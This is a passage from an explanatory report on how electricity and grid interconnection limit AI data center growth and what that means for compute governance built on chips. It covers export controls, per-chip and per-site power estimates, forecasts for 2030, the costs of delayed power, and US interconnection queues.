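# Electricity and grid capacity as a limit on AI computing, and what it means for governance built on chips

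## Why AI governance was built on chips, and what a power limit would change

Companies train and run advanced AI models in data centers, buildings that hold thousands of specialized chips and the equipment that powers, connects and cools them. Compute means both the processing capacity of those chips and the amount of calculation they perform. Compute governance means using control over computing hardware, or knowledge of it, to influence who develops AI and under what conditions. Its best-known example is the export controls that the United States placed on AI chips bound for China in October 2022. After 2023, electricity also began to limit data centers, because developers could not always get enough of it in time for the chips they meant to run. Some analysts concluded that power had replaced chips as the main limit on AI. If they are right, governments may need to rethink policies that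 depend on chips being the scarce input.

### How compute came to look governable

Buchanan (2020), in *The AI triad and what it means for national security strategy*, described modern AI as a product of computing power, algorithms and data. Computers execute the algorithms, and the algorithms learn from the data. Most of the computing happens during training or inference. In training, a developer passes huge amounts of text, images or other data through a model and adjusts the model to improve its outputs. In inference, the finished model responds to users.

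For years policymakers thought mostly about data and algorithms. An article from CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, criticized them for treating compute as "a boring commodity". But in 2018 OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. Later counts found a slower pace, closer to a doubling every six months. More compute also led fairly predictably to better performance. And compute was "unusually quantifiable", whereas nobody had a good way to track progress in algorithms or the value of a dataset.

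*Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Hwang, 2018) is an early case for regulating AI through hardware, because a few firms make it, outsiders can monitor it, and it cannot evade regulators the way software can. Hwang warned that this advantage might not last, because researchers could find methods that need less compute, and a hardware shortage would push them to look.

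Two groups with different worries took up the idea. The first, security analysts in Washington, wanted to keep the United States ahead of China. In *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, Khan (2019) searched the supply chain for chokepoints, stages controlled by so few firms that governments can restrict access through them. The tightest was photolithography, in which a machine uses light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML was the only seller of the most advanced machines, which cost more than $100 million each, and only ASML and Japan's Nikon sold the next best. Khan thought China was very unlikely to build a competitive industry of its own within a decade.

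People concerned with the safety of AI itself also saw a use for controls on compute. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a 2021 series of posts written under Stanford's Existential Risks Initiative, proposed restricting compute for less cautious developers, whatever their nationality. It argued that compute was easier to govern than talent or ideas because the hardware takes up physical space, uses a lot of energy, and comes from few suppliers. Electricity was therefore part of the argument from early on, but as a way to notice AI projects rather than as something that might run short.

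Those who agreed that hardware mattered still had to decide which hardware to control. In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, Flynn (2020) favored restricting the machines that make chips and argued that restricting chips alone would backfire. The cautionary case was the Chinese supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight. When US controls stopped Intel from supplying processors for it, China used its own, and the machine ranked as the world's fastest for two years. The income Intel lost went to Chinese chip designers, who also gained experience.

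### Four properties of compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) later made the case most fully. It named four properties that together set compute apart from the other inputs to AI.

The first is detectability. A large AI project needs thousands of chips in one or more industrial buildings, with cooling equipment and a heavy electricity supply. Sastry and colleagues estimated the power needed for a cluster of 20,000 H100s, the leading Nvidia chip of the time. Nvidia sold them in systems of eight that draw 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs more than 25 megawatts, not counting storage, networking or cooling. A data center that draws this much power is hard to hide, though an owner could put it underground or inside another industrial site. Finding the building does not reveal what runs inside it. Most large data centers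 do ordinary computing, and a regulator needs the owner's cooperation to learn what a particular one is doing.

Excludability means that whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them. Two developers cannot use the same processing capacity at the same moment, and the holder can lock a user out through software or, more crudely, by disconnecting the network or power supply. Data and algorithms are harder to withhold. Once someone has published an algorithm, others can easily copy it. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method.

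Compute is also quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips, and each model of chip has a known speed, memory and communication bandwidth, so governments can write rules with numerical thresholds. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required US developers to notify the government of any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. However, the number of operations is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and better algorithms keep lowering the number needed for a given ability.

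The last property is supply chain concentration. In early 2024 the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines from ASML. Nvidia at the time had over 90 percent of the market for designing data center GPUs, the type of chip used for most AI work. New suppliers could not easily enter because ASML's machines had taken decades and billions of dollars to develop.

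Sastry and colleagues also graded data, algorithms and talent on each property. Compute rated high on all four, and no other input rated high on any. Data and algorithms are hard to detect. Algorithms are the hardest input to withhold, and data has the least concentrated supply. Talent got middling grades except on quantifiability, where it ranked last because citation counts and similar metrics are limited measures of a researcher's ability.

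These are judgments rather than measurements, and the four properties do not carry equal weight. Concentration strengthens the other three, since chips are far easier to count and withhold when they all come from a handful of factories. It also gives compute governance its international reach. Any government can inspect the data centers on its own soil, but very few can decide what goes into data centers in another country. Those few can do so only because the supply chain runs through them or their allies.

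### The export controls of October 2022

The United States used that reach on October 7, 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a license to send certain high-performance chips, or computers containing them, to China, with a presumption that officials would deny most applications. One technical threshold, listed in Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), was the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, which matters when thousands of chips work on one model. The rule also restricted chipmaking equipment and covered goods destined for Chinese supercomputers. It widened the range of foreign-made products that 28 listed Chinese organizations could not receive without a license, and required Americans to get a license before helping China produce advanced chips. Its stated aims were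 to limit China's military modernization, including nuclear weapons work, and its surveillance of citizens. CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* called the result a "de facto ban" on selling China the most advanced AI chips, at a time when US companies designed more than 90 percent of the AI chips in Chinese data centers. By restricting both equipment and chips, Washington partly met Flynn's objection. It has revised the policy several times since.

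### Electricity, from the power plant to the chip

A chip does nothing without electricity, and the vocabulary of electricity has a trap in it. Power is a rate: how fast a machine uses electricity at a given moment. Engineers measure it in watts. A thousand watts make a kilowatt, a thousand kilowatts a megawatt (MW), and a thousand megawatts a gigawatt (GW), which is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Energy is the total used over time, which they count in watt-hours. (The phrase "computing power" is just another name for compute and has nothing to do with watts.)

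According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 25,000 GPUs that drew around 30 MW, about as much as 25,000 American homes. Over the 95 days of training, that comes to about 68,000 megawatt-hours of energy. For a developer looking for a site, the 30 MW of power is usually harder to secure than the total energy. A region can produce plenty of energy over a year and still be unable to deliver another 30 MW to one address on the hottest afternoon in August, when air conditioning pushes up demand.

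Several organizations are involved in getting electricity to AI chips. Generators (the term covers both the machines and the companies that own them) produce the electricity. Transmission lines carry it long distances at high voltage to substations, where transformers lower the voltage for local use. A utility delivers it to customers and bills them, and in some places also owns the power plants. A grid operator balances supply and demand across a region from second to second, because the grid stores almost no electricity. In some regions the utility does this too. Regulators are public bodies that set the rules, including what utilities may charge and which investment costs they may pass on to customers. In the United States, each state has its own regulator, and a federal commission oversees transmission between states.

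A data center that wants a large grid connection may need agreement, equipment or money from most of these parties. Chips come from a few global suppliers and can be flown almost anywhere, while electricity has thousands of producers but a data center can use only what reaches its site.

### Which input binds

A binding constraint is the input whose increase, with all others unchanged, would raise the amount of compute in operation. For chips and electricity the relation is simple:

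**compute in operation = the smaller of (chips available × performance per chip) and (power available × performance per watt)**

"Performance per watt" here has to count every watt the site draws, including cooling and electrical losses, since those use up the connection too.

Suppose each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, needs 2 kilowatts, so one megawatt runs 500 chips. The cases below are invented, but the arithmetic is the same at any scale.

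| Case | Chips available | Power available | Chips the power can run | Chips in operation | Binding input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new site | 10,000 | 30 MW | 15,000 | 10,000 | Chips |
| The same site after a large chip order | 20,000 | 30 MW | 15,000 | 15,000 | Power |
| The same site after a grid upgrade | 20,000 | 50 MW | 25,000 | 20,000 | Chips |
| Country A | 1,000,000 | 1.6 GW | 800,000 | 800,000 | Power |
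| Country B | 200,000 | 2 GW | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | Chips |

The site's limit switches twice without any change in technology. After the big chip order, 5,000 chips sit in their boxes, so a few more megawatts would add a lot of computing capacity, while another 5,000 chips of the same kind would add none. A visitor that year would report that power was the bottleneck, but that finding would soon be out of date.

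The two countries show why there may be no single answer to whether chips or power limits AI computing. Country A cannot use more chips without more electricity, while Country B already has spare electricity and needs chips. Totals can hide this difference. Together the countries have 1.2 million chips and enough electricity for 1.8 million, which suggests that only chips are scarce. Yet 200,000 chips are idle in Country A because the spare electricity is in Country B. The same thing can happen within a country if one region's grid is full and another's has room.

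Firms in Country A's position have a reason to build abroad. IFP argued in 2024 that US firms were already in this position. It said that chip shortages affected data centers everywhere, but that power was the main technological barrier to building in the United States in particular. It pointed to US-owned firms looking to Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. Judging whether IFP was right requires evidence beyond the formula.

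Chips still matter when power is the limit, because more efficient chips do more work with the same electricity. Suppose the site with 20,000 chips and 30 MW replaces them with a new model that does three times the work for one and a half times the electricity. Each new chip needs 3 kilowatts, so the site can run only 10,000 of them, but those do as much work as 30,000 old ones. That is twice the site's previous compute, since 30 MW could run only 15,000 of the old chips. A buyer who cannot get efficient chips needs more electricity for the same result.

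The formula assumes every operating chip is fully used, and it leaves out the buildings, networking equipment and money that a data center also needs. It also describes a single moment, whereas developers order chips and electricity years ahead and can misjudge either.

A power limit would affect the older case for compute governance. Hwang worried that AI might come to need less hardware. Under a power limit, developers would still need the hardware but, in some places, might have more of it than they could switch on. Denying chips to a country with spare electricity might be as effective as ever, while a limit on domestic chip sales might have no effect as long as the grid has no spare capacity.

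Another question is whether governments can use electricity itself to observe, slow or set conditions on AI development, or whether it only determines where the data centers go. Electricity looks promising on some of the four properties: a large data center is a conspicuous customer, a meter measures the power it draws, and someone can disconnect it. It looks much worse on concentration. Electricity has no counterpart to ASML through which one government could limit another country's supply, and companies can build their own power plants.

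## How much electricity AI computing needs

The hypothetical sites above allowed 2 kilowatts for each chip and everything that supports it, but current chips need more. How much more depends on what is counted. Figures for the same data center can differ twofold because some cover only the chips and others cover the whole site.

### From one chip to a whole site

Nvidia sells its B300 chip in a system called GB300. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs B300s at Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee. *Colossus 2* (2026), a profile of the site by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, quotes a company filing that describes a cluster of 110,000 of these chips with 220 MW of "compute power". That is 2 kilowatts per chip. Epoch takes the 220 MW to cover only the servers that hold the chips.

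A site has to secure a good deal more than that. Epoch AI estimates the rest with three multipliers. A server at full load draws 1.53 times as much as its AI chips alone, because it also contains ordinary processors and the links between chips. Network switches and the machines that manage the cluster raise the total by a factor of 1.14, which gives the IT power, the power of all the computing equipment. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply that by another 1.4, which gives the facility power. Engineers call this last ratio power usage effectiveness, or PUE. Applied to the Memphis cluster, the multipliers give these figures:

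| Counting up to | Multiplier | One B300 | 110,000 B300s | Share of the total that this layer adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI chip alone | | 1.3 kW | 144 MW | 41% |
| The server | 1.53 | 2.0 kW | 220 MW | 22% |
| All computing equipment (IT power) | 1.14 | 2.3 kW | 251 MW | 9% |
| The whole site (facility power) | 1.4 | 3.2 kW | 351 MW | 29% |

The multipliers combine to 2.44, so Epoch says that GPUs account for about 40 percent of the power in an AI data center. This figure is approximate because Epoch took the server and network multipliers from the specifications of Nvidia's slightly older GB200, and because the efficiency of cooling equipment varies by up to a factor of two. For hyperscalers, the few companies such as Google and Amazon that build on the largest scale, Epoch assumes a PUE of 1.2. At that ratio, a B300 needs 2.7 kilowatts in total, of which the chip itself uses nearly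 half.

Cooling takes so much electricity because the chips are packed close together. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an Nvidia rack of 72 GPUs stands a little over two meters tall and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Almost all of that electricity turns into heat.

The layers are easy to confuse. The SpaceXAI filing gives server power, Epoch AI ranks sites by IT power, and a utility has to deliver facility power. A data center with 1 GW of IT power may therefore need a 1.2 or 1.4 GW connection. All of these figures are capacities, meaning the most a site can draw. Epoch estimates that average consumption is 60 to 80 percent of capacity, because machines are sometimes idle or stopped for maintenance.

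### Why power grows more slowly than compute

A B300 draws more power than an H100 but does roughly 1.6 times as much computing per watt. Including its share of the server, a B300 draws 2 kilowatts, 1.6 times the H100's 1.3 or so, and by Epoch's count it does about 2.5 times as much computing.

Training a model has another variable, time. A training run takes a certain amount of energy, and a developer who spreads it over twice as many days needs half the power. So for the largest training runs:

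**growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (gain in efficiency × growth in training time)**

*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, found that the compute used to train leading models had grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. According to Epoch AI, the energy efficiency of leading GPUs has improved by 40 percent a year in recent years, and training runs have lengthened by 26 to 50 percent a year. Dividing the growth in compute by the growth in efficiency and in training time, using the midpoint of 38 percent for the latter, gives the growth in the power needed for training, 4.2 ÷ (1.4 × 1.38), or a factor of about 2.2 a year. This matches the growth that Epoch measured directly from the power of the clusters on which companies trained their models.

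Training time will probably not keep growing at that pace. Many runs already last more than 100 days, and a developer who trains for much longer risks finishing with a model built on outdated methods. Epoch expects runs to lengthen by only 10 to 20 percent a year through 2030. At 15 percent, the same formula gives power growth of 4.2 ÷ (1.4 × 1.15), or a factor of about 2.6 a year. This would be faster than before, even if compute and chip efficiency grew at the same rates. But it assumes that developers respond to the limit on time by building bigger clusters, and Epoch notes that they might instead accept slower growth in compute.

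The length of training runs doesn't affect a data center's computing capacity, so only efficiency gains make that capacity grow faster than the center's power. According to Epoch AI, the largest site's computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Computing capacity has therefore grown about 3.3-fold a year and power about 2.3-fold, a ratio of 1.4, which is the same 40 percent efficiency gain. The gap at OpenAI is similar. Epoch AI found that the company tripled its power capacity in 2024 and again in 2025, while its computing power grew around fourfold each year.

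Chip efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, so it doubles in two years, while the compute used in the largest training runs doubles in less than six months. Better chips therefore slow the growth in demand for electricity but don't come close to stopping it.

### What companies had built by late 2026

Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 at full load would take about 30 GW, close to the peak demand of New York State. Epoch multiplied the rated power of each type of chip by the number sold, then by 2.5 to include the power used by everything around the chips. The result is closer to an upper limit than to a measurement of actual use, because some of those chips were not yet in a working data center and few chips run at full load all the time.

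Epoch also estimates power use site by site, from satellite images, permits and company statements. By late November 2026 its database held 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. If the missing sites use as much power per unit of computing as the listed ones, the world total for facility power is about 44 GW, with a range of 26 to 68 GW.

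The largest site was Colossus 2, with 1,246 MW of IT power, followed by the data center Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with 1,037 MW, and the one Oracle runs for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, with 824 MW. This ranking is uncertain. Early in the month, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked New Carlisle first, and Epoch AI warns that about one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4. The speed of construction is clearer. Workers began clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025, and the site had 239 MW of IT power by that October and 946 MW by June 2026.

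This is faster than EPRI and Epoch expected in August 2025. They estimated that the largest training runs at the time used 100 to 150 MW of facility power, and forecast 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and more than 4 GW by 2030. At a PUE of 1.4, Colossus 2 already has about 1.7 GW of facility power, which is within the 2028 range. However, the forecast was for single training runs, and SpaceXAI shares the site with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. The site is large enough for a 2028-sized run two years early, but no one may have trained a model on all of it.

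Abilene is a clearer test because EPRI listed the plan, which was for 1.2 GW and 400,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips by 2026. Epoch's estimate for November 2026 works out to about 1.15 GW of facility power and the computing capacity of about 400,000 such chips, so the project arrived roughly on time and at full size.

The forecast for the United States as a whole is harder to judge because its starting point looks too low. EPRI put US AI capacity at 5 GW in August 2025 and projected more than 50 GW by 2030. If the country had half of the world's capacity, as Epoch assumed, EPRI's starting figure implies about 10 GW worldwide. Yet Epoch's count of chips sold gave 30 GW only a few months later. Real growth cannot explain most of that gap, since even OpenAI, which was growing faster than the industry, took a year to triple its capacity. The two methods evidently measure different things, so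 growth rates from one should not be applied to totals from the other.

The record may not keep doubling every ten months. From the late 2026 level, that pace would produce a site with more than 4 GW of IT power by mid-2028, but the largest project that Epoch expects by then, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, would have 2.3 GW. A larger one could still appear, because Epoch lists only sites where construction has begun, and Colossus 2 shows how much a company can build in 16 months. Companies may also stop needing ever larger single sites. Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses, which lets a training run use more power than any one campus can supply.

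### Forecasts for 2030, and reasons to doubt them

Forecasts for 2030 differ widely and use different units. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that all data centers, including those that do no AI work, will use 950 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. A terawatt-hour is a million megawatt-hours. Deloitte's forecast, cited by Brookings, is 1,065 TWh. The IEA's 950 TWh is an average draw of 108 gigawatts (GW) over the year, which would require 135 to 180 GW of capacity if data centers used 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average.

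Forecasters who start from AI chips get higher numbers. Epoch and EPRI found that AI capacity worldwide could plausibly exceed 100 GW by 2030. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) describes a trend that reaches 100 GW in the United States alone. The highest projection, from RAND, is up to 327 GW for AI data centers, about twice the capacity implied by the IEA's forecast for all data centers (RAND figure cited in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, 2025).

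RAND's figure depends on exponential growth in the supply of chips, and that growth has slowed. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The IEA also thinks that shortages of chips, grid equipment and grid connections have made scenarios with faster growth over the next few years less likely, though it sees room for growth to speed up after 2030.

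The most forceful sceptic is Amory Lovins, an energy analyst known for his work on efficiency. Lovins (2025) warned in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* that overbuilding could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. He cites a precedent from 1999, when the US coal industry claimed that information technology would need half of the nation's electricity by 2020. Many officials believed the claim, and investors lost money on hundreds of power plants that nobody needed.

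Lovins argues that AI's demand for electricity could fall short of forecasts even if AI succeeds. That demand is the amount of AI that people will pay for times the electricity each use takes, and both are products of further unknowns, so errors multiply. He estimated that technical efficiency was quadrupling every year. Forecasters also rarely know when a data center will switch from training to inference, which he expects to be a lighter and more sporadic load. By February 2025 the Texas grid operator had received requests to connect 99 GW of new loads of all kinds, up from 41 GW a year before, on a system whose record peak was 85.5 GW. When a power plant is built for a customer who never arrives, households often have to pay for it, so Lovins wants developers to guarantee their payments with bonds or insurance.

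The evidence since then has gone against Lovins on efficiency. The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, faster than he assumed, yet electricity use at AI-focused data centers rose 50 percent in 2025. People shifted to video generation, reasoning models and agents, which can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a simple text answer. There is also less waste left to remove. Mytton points out in *AI data center energy in 2026* that earlier savings came from moving work from inefficient company server rooms to modern cloud data centers, where the AI labs started.

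His doubts about announced projects have held up much better. *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), from Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, tracked proposals for campuses of more than 100 MW. Developers proposed 181 GW in 2025, twice as much as in 2024. Of the projects proposed between 2021 and 2024, 48 percent were uncertain, delayed or stalled, 3 percent had been cancelled, and only 12 percent had at least their early phases running. Uptime expects developers to build half of all proposed campuses and half of those to reach their planned power, which would bring about a quarter of the planned total into use.

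If only a quarter of the 181 GW proposed in a single year is built, that is still 45 GW, nearly 60 percent of it for AI. Utilities that plan for every announcement will build far too much, but dismissing the announcements would also be a mistake.

### What a gigawatt costs, and what a late one costs

The costs of a site with 1 GW of facility power show why developers often seem indifferent to the price of electricity but desperate to get it soon.

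If the site runs at full capacity for all 8,760 hours in a year, it uses 8.76 TWh, which costs $526 million at $60 per megawatt-hour. At a more typical 60 to 80 percent of capacity, the bill is between $315 million and $420 million.

Epoch estimates that such a site costs about $30 billion to build. Servers and network equipment make up $20.5 billion of that, and land, buildings and utility works the other $9.5 billion. For construction, Epoch assumes $12 million per megawatt of IT power, which is consistent with the $10 million to $12 million that *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) lists for Virginia, Atlanta and Dallas.

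Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says only that AI hardware lasts "several years" and that the exact figure is controversial. If it lasts five years, the site uses up $4.1 billion of hardware a year, eight times its annual electricity bill at full load. If it lasts seven, the site uses up $2.9 billion a year, more than five times the bill.

The second part of the table shows what happens if the price of electricity doubles, or if power arrives six months after the building and its chips are ready. It also assumes that the building lasts 20 years and that the cost of capital is 8 percent a year.

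| A site with 1 GW of facility power | Cost |
|---|---|
| Doubled electricity price, for one year | $0.5 billion |
| Doubled electricity price, for five years | $2.6 billion |
| Six-month delay: idle hardware | $2.1 billion |
| Six-month delay: idle building | $0.2 billion |
| Six-month delay: financing | $1.2 billion |
| Six-month delay: total | $3.5 billion |

The delay costs more than paying double for the chips' entire five-year life. A developer facing a wait of more than about four and a half months would do better to accept the doubled price. This comparison leaves out any profit the site would have earned.

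The result depends on the chips having already been delivered. A developer who can postpone the order avoids most of the $3.5 billion and loses only six months of profit. But developers order chips well ahead, and hardware loses value even in storage. If efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, chips bought six months later do about 18 percent more work per watt.

Ostrovsky concludes that companies willing to pay for the chips will probably pay for the power too. This explains why developers care so much about speed to power, the time from choosing a site to having usable electricity there, and why some accept costlier off-grid supply. A government that delayed this site's connection by half a year would hurt the company far more than one that doubled the price of its electricity through a tax. The tax would raise the yearly cost of running the site by about a tenth, which is unlikely to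 stop a company that expects AI to be worth the rest of the cost.

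## Why connecting a data center to the grid takes years

A half-year delay is short for the American grid. A spokesman for Digital Realty, which owns more than 300 data centers, said in 2025 that a three-year wait for electricity was normal in most of the United States and that waits were longer in Silicon Valley and northern Virginia (Gittelsohn and Ma, *Data centers in Nvidia’s hometown stand empty awaiting power*, 2025). Dominion Energy, which serves northern Virginia, said in 2024 that some large data centers might wait seven years. A data center takes only two or three years to build, according to *Interconnection Processes for Large Loads* (Thomas and Matevosyan, 2026), a report for a nonprofit group of grid engineers.

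Before a data center can connect, engineers have to study whether the grid can supply it, and then someone has to build whatever is missing. Most reforms speed up the studies, but in some places construction is the main delay.

### Two queues

An interconnection queue is the list of projects waiting for a grid operator or utility to study and approve their connection. Power plants and large loads wait in separate queues under different rules. A large load is a customer, such as a data center, whose demand is big enough to need its own study.

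The process for connecting power plants to the grid is older and more uniform than the one for large loads such as data centers. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates the connection of plants that sell wholesale electricity across state lines, and in much of the country regional grid operators manage the queue of plants waiting to connect. Large loads have traditionally applied to the local utility. Thomas and Matevosyan found a complete connection process for large loads in only a minority of places. Many utilities improvise, and most existing procedures date from a time when a big customer needed 50 or 100 MW.

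PJM, the largest US grid, serves an area between Chicago, New Jersey and North Carolina. When a utility there takes on a data center, it notifies PJM of the new load and amends its existing service agreement, according to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). The utility does not have to put the data center in the queue with power plants waiting to connect.

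The power plant queue still affects data centers, because a new line is useless without enough generation to supply it. In 2025 PJM's electricity suppliers paid $14.7 billion at auction to secure enough capacity for their customers, up from $2.2 billion a year earlier. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026), a magazine article, attributes much of the increase to renewable projects stuck in PJM's queue for five years or more. According to the article, the auction would have cost 63 percent less if 30 percent of those projects had been connected. That figure assumes the projects would have been built, but most projects that enter a queue never are.

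### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer wants 300 MW for a new campus. Where a full process exists, Thomas and Matevosyan divide it into seven phases.

The developer starts by talking to the utility about sites and likely dates, then files an application. The application gives the campus's location, electrical design and maximum demand, and a schedule for how that demand will grow. The developer also pays a deposit, and many utilities ask for proof that it owns or leases the land. The utility quickly checks nearby lines and substations, which may be enough to rule the site out.

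In the next step, the system impact study, engineers add the campus to a computer model of the grid and simulate the hours of highest demand to check whether lines would overload or voltages would go out of range. They also simulate equipment failures. In a hypothetical case, two lines supply the area around the campus, each able to carry 500 MW, and existing customers there use 400 MW on the hottest afternoon of the year. The campus would add 300 MW, raising demand to 700 MW, which is within the 1,000 MW that the two lines can carry together. But the grid has to keep working if one line fails, and the other can carry only 500 MW. The engineers therefore conclude that the area needs a third line before the campus can have its full 300 MW.

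On a mild night, when the neighbors use 200 MW, the same campus could run at full power even with one line out. Works in Progress argues on these grounds that the United States has enough electricity for its data centers but fails to deliver it. In 2024, 42 percent of the main Texas grid's capacity went unused half of the time. The argument is fair for most hours, but not for the peak hours that planners study. ERCOT, which runs that grid, forecasts that it will not have enough power to meet demand in the summer of 2028, and PJM could not buy all the future capacity it wanted in 2025.

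The study also has to cover how the data center's demand changes, which can happen very quickly as computing work starts and stops. SPP, the grid operator for much of the central United States, limits new large loads to changes of 20 MW per minute unless it instructs otherwise. Under that limit, our 300 MW campus would need at least 15 minutes to go from idle to full power.

A facilities study follows, in which the utility designs the substation and other equipment. The developer now has a price and must decide whether to proceed. If it does, the two sides sign an agreement that fixes the schedule, who pays for what, and how the campus must operate once connected. The utility starts the upgrades only after this agreement, while the developer builds the campus. After tests, the utility energizes the site, or switches on the supply. A developer can get through all the studies and still wait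 years for full power because the third line isn't finished.

### Why one withdrawal delays others

Queues are traditionally first-come, first-served, and engineers study each project on the assumption that everyone ahead of it will build. Suppose a second developer applies for 200 MW in the same area. The engineers' model already includes the first campus and its third line. Total demand would be 900 MW, and with one line out the other two could carry 1,000 MW, so the engineers conclude that the second project needs no new line.

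Then the first developer withdraws, and the utility drops the third line from its plan. Demand in the area would now be 600 MW, more than the 500 MW that one surviving line could carry. The utility has to redo the study, and the second developer learns that its project needs a new line after all, perhaps at its own expense. If it withdraws too, the next project in the queue may also need a new study.

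Works in Progress gives an extreme case from the power plant queue. A 242 MW wind farm was already running when a restudy raised its bill for grid upgrades from $33.5 million to $99 million, or from about $140,000 to $410,000 per megawatt.

Developers withdraw so often because many were never committed to building at the site. Applying has cost very little compared with the value of an early place in line, so some apply before they have a customer. Others apply in several places for a single data center and plan to keep whichever connection comes first. Thomas and Matevosyan describe this as a hedge by applicants who cannot find out in advance how long a connection will take or what it will cost. Each extra application makes the wait longer and harder to predict, which gives other developers more reason to hedge.

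### What the queue figures measure

The most-quoted figures measure different things, and several cover only power plants. PJM's queue for new plants, which it had reopened under new rules, had 811 applications in April 2026, according to ENR's *Grid Operator PJM Interconnection Aims Changes to Speed New Capacity Adds*.

| Figure | Date | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 months | 2005 | Median wait of a power plant for its connection | Works in Progress |
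| 55 months | 2023 | The same | Works in Progress |
| 34 months | Agreements signed in 2023 | Median time from request to signed agreement | Works in Progress |
| 72% | Requests since 2000 | Share that developers eventually withdrew | Works in Progress |
| 220 GW | April 2026 | Power plants in PJM's reopened queue | ENR |
| 176 GW | February 2026 | Peak demand of more than 650 planned US data centers | Thomas and Matevosyan |
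| 143.5 GW | October 2025 | Data centers asking to connect in Texas | Works in Progress |
| Over 410 GW | March 2026 | All large loads asking to connect in Texas | Thomas and Matevosyan |

The 34 months end when the developer signs an agreement, before the utility has built any upgrades, so this figure does not conflict with the 55 months. The difference between them is not the construction time, because the plants that signed in 2023 were mostly not the ones that finished waiting that year. Works in Progress reports that every US grid has more power plant capacity waiting to connect than its customers use at the peak.

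Texas shows how far connection requests can exceed what will be built. By October 2025, data centers alone had requested 1.7 times the grid's record peak demand of about 86 GW. By March 2026, requests from all large loads had reached almost five times that record, and data centers made up nearly 88 percent of the projects. The Texas queue was also more than twice the 176 GW of planned data centers that the research firm Cleanview had counted nationwide a month earlier, so the two figures cannot both be good forecasts.

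MISO, the grid operator for a band of states from Minnesota to Louisiana, has the opposite problem. It listed only about 13 GW of new large loads, although data center capacity has grown faster there than in any other region, by 43 percent a year since 2020, according to the law firm Day Pitney. The list is probably short partly because regional operators outside Texas often hear about a data center only when the local utility asks for new transmission.

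Even genuine requests overstate what the grid will have to supply, because developers ask for the most they might ever need and data centers seldom draw their full capacity. The 72 percent withdrawal rate comes from power plants, so it shouldn't be applied to data centers, although the result would be close to Uptime Institute's guess that a quarter of planned campus capacity will come into use. Adding even a quarter of the 410 GW would more than double the Texas peak.

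Utilities still have to plan for a specific amount of demand. PJM tries to filter weak projects out of its forecast, which shows peak demand growing by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, 30 GW of it from data centers. But the estimates behind the forecast are unstable. ComEd, the utility for the Chicago area, recently told PJM to expect 11 GW of extra demand by 2040, 6 GW more than it had submitted the year before.

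### Santa Clara

In November 2025 two large data center buildings stood empty in Santa Clara, California. Digital Realty had applied to build one in 2019, and Stack Infrastructure had sought planning approval for the other in 2021. Each was designed for 48 MW of computing equipment. The city-owned utility, Silicon Valley Power, had agreements with both companies but could not yet supply them in full. It was spending $450 million on upgrades that it expected to finish in 2028.

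Digital Realty had built the shell of its data center but had not installed the computing equipment, which is the expensive part. Gittelsohn and Ma's report therefore doesn't support the claim, often made about this case, that AI chips are sitting unused for lack of power. A shell accounts for 20 to 25 percent of what Digital Realty spends on a finished data center. At the company's US average of $13.3 million per megawatt, a 48 MW center costs about $640 million, so the shell cost roughly $130 million to $160 million, or more at Silicon Valley prices. Stack was advertising 12 MW for immediate lease, and Digital Realty hoped to get its remaining power by the end of 2025, well ahead of the utility's schedule.

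The buildings were also meant for cloud customers, such as high-frequency traders, who need a fast response and will pay more to be close to a city. An AI company training a model doesn't need that speed, so it can go where power is available. Together the two sites would hold 96 MW of equipment, less than a tenth of Amazon's New Carlisle campus. They are good evidence that a local grid can delay the use of a finished building for years, but not of how much AI computing the country has lost.

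### Dublin and West London

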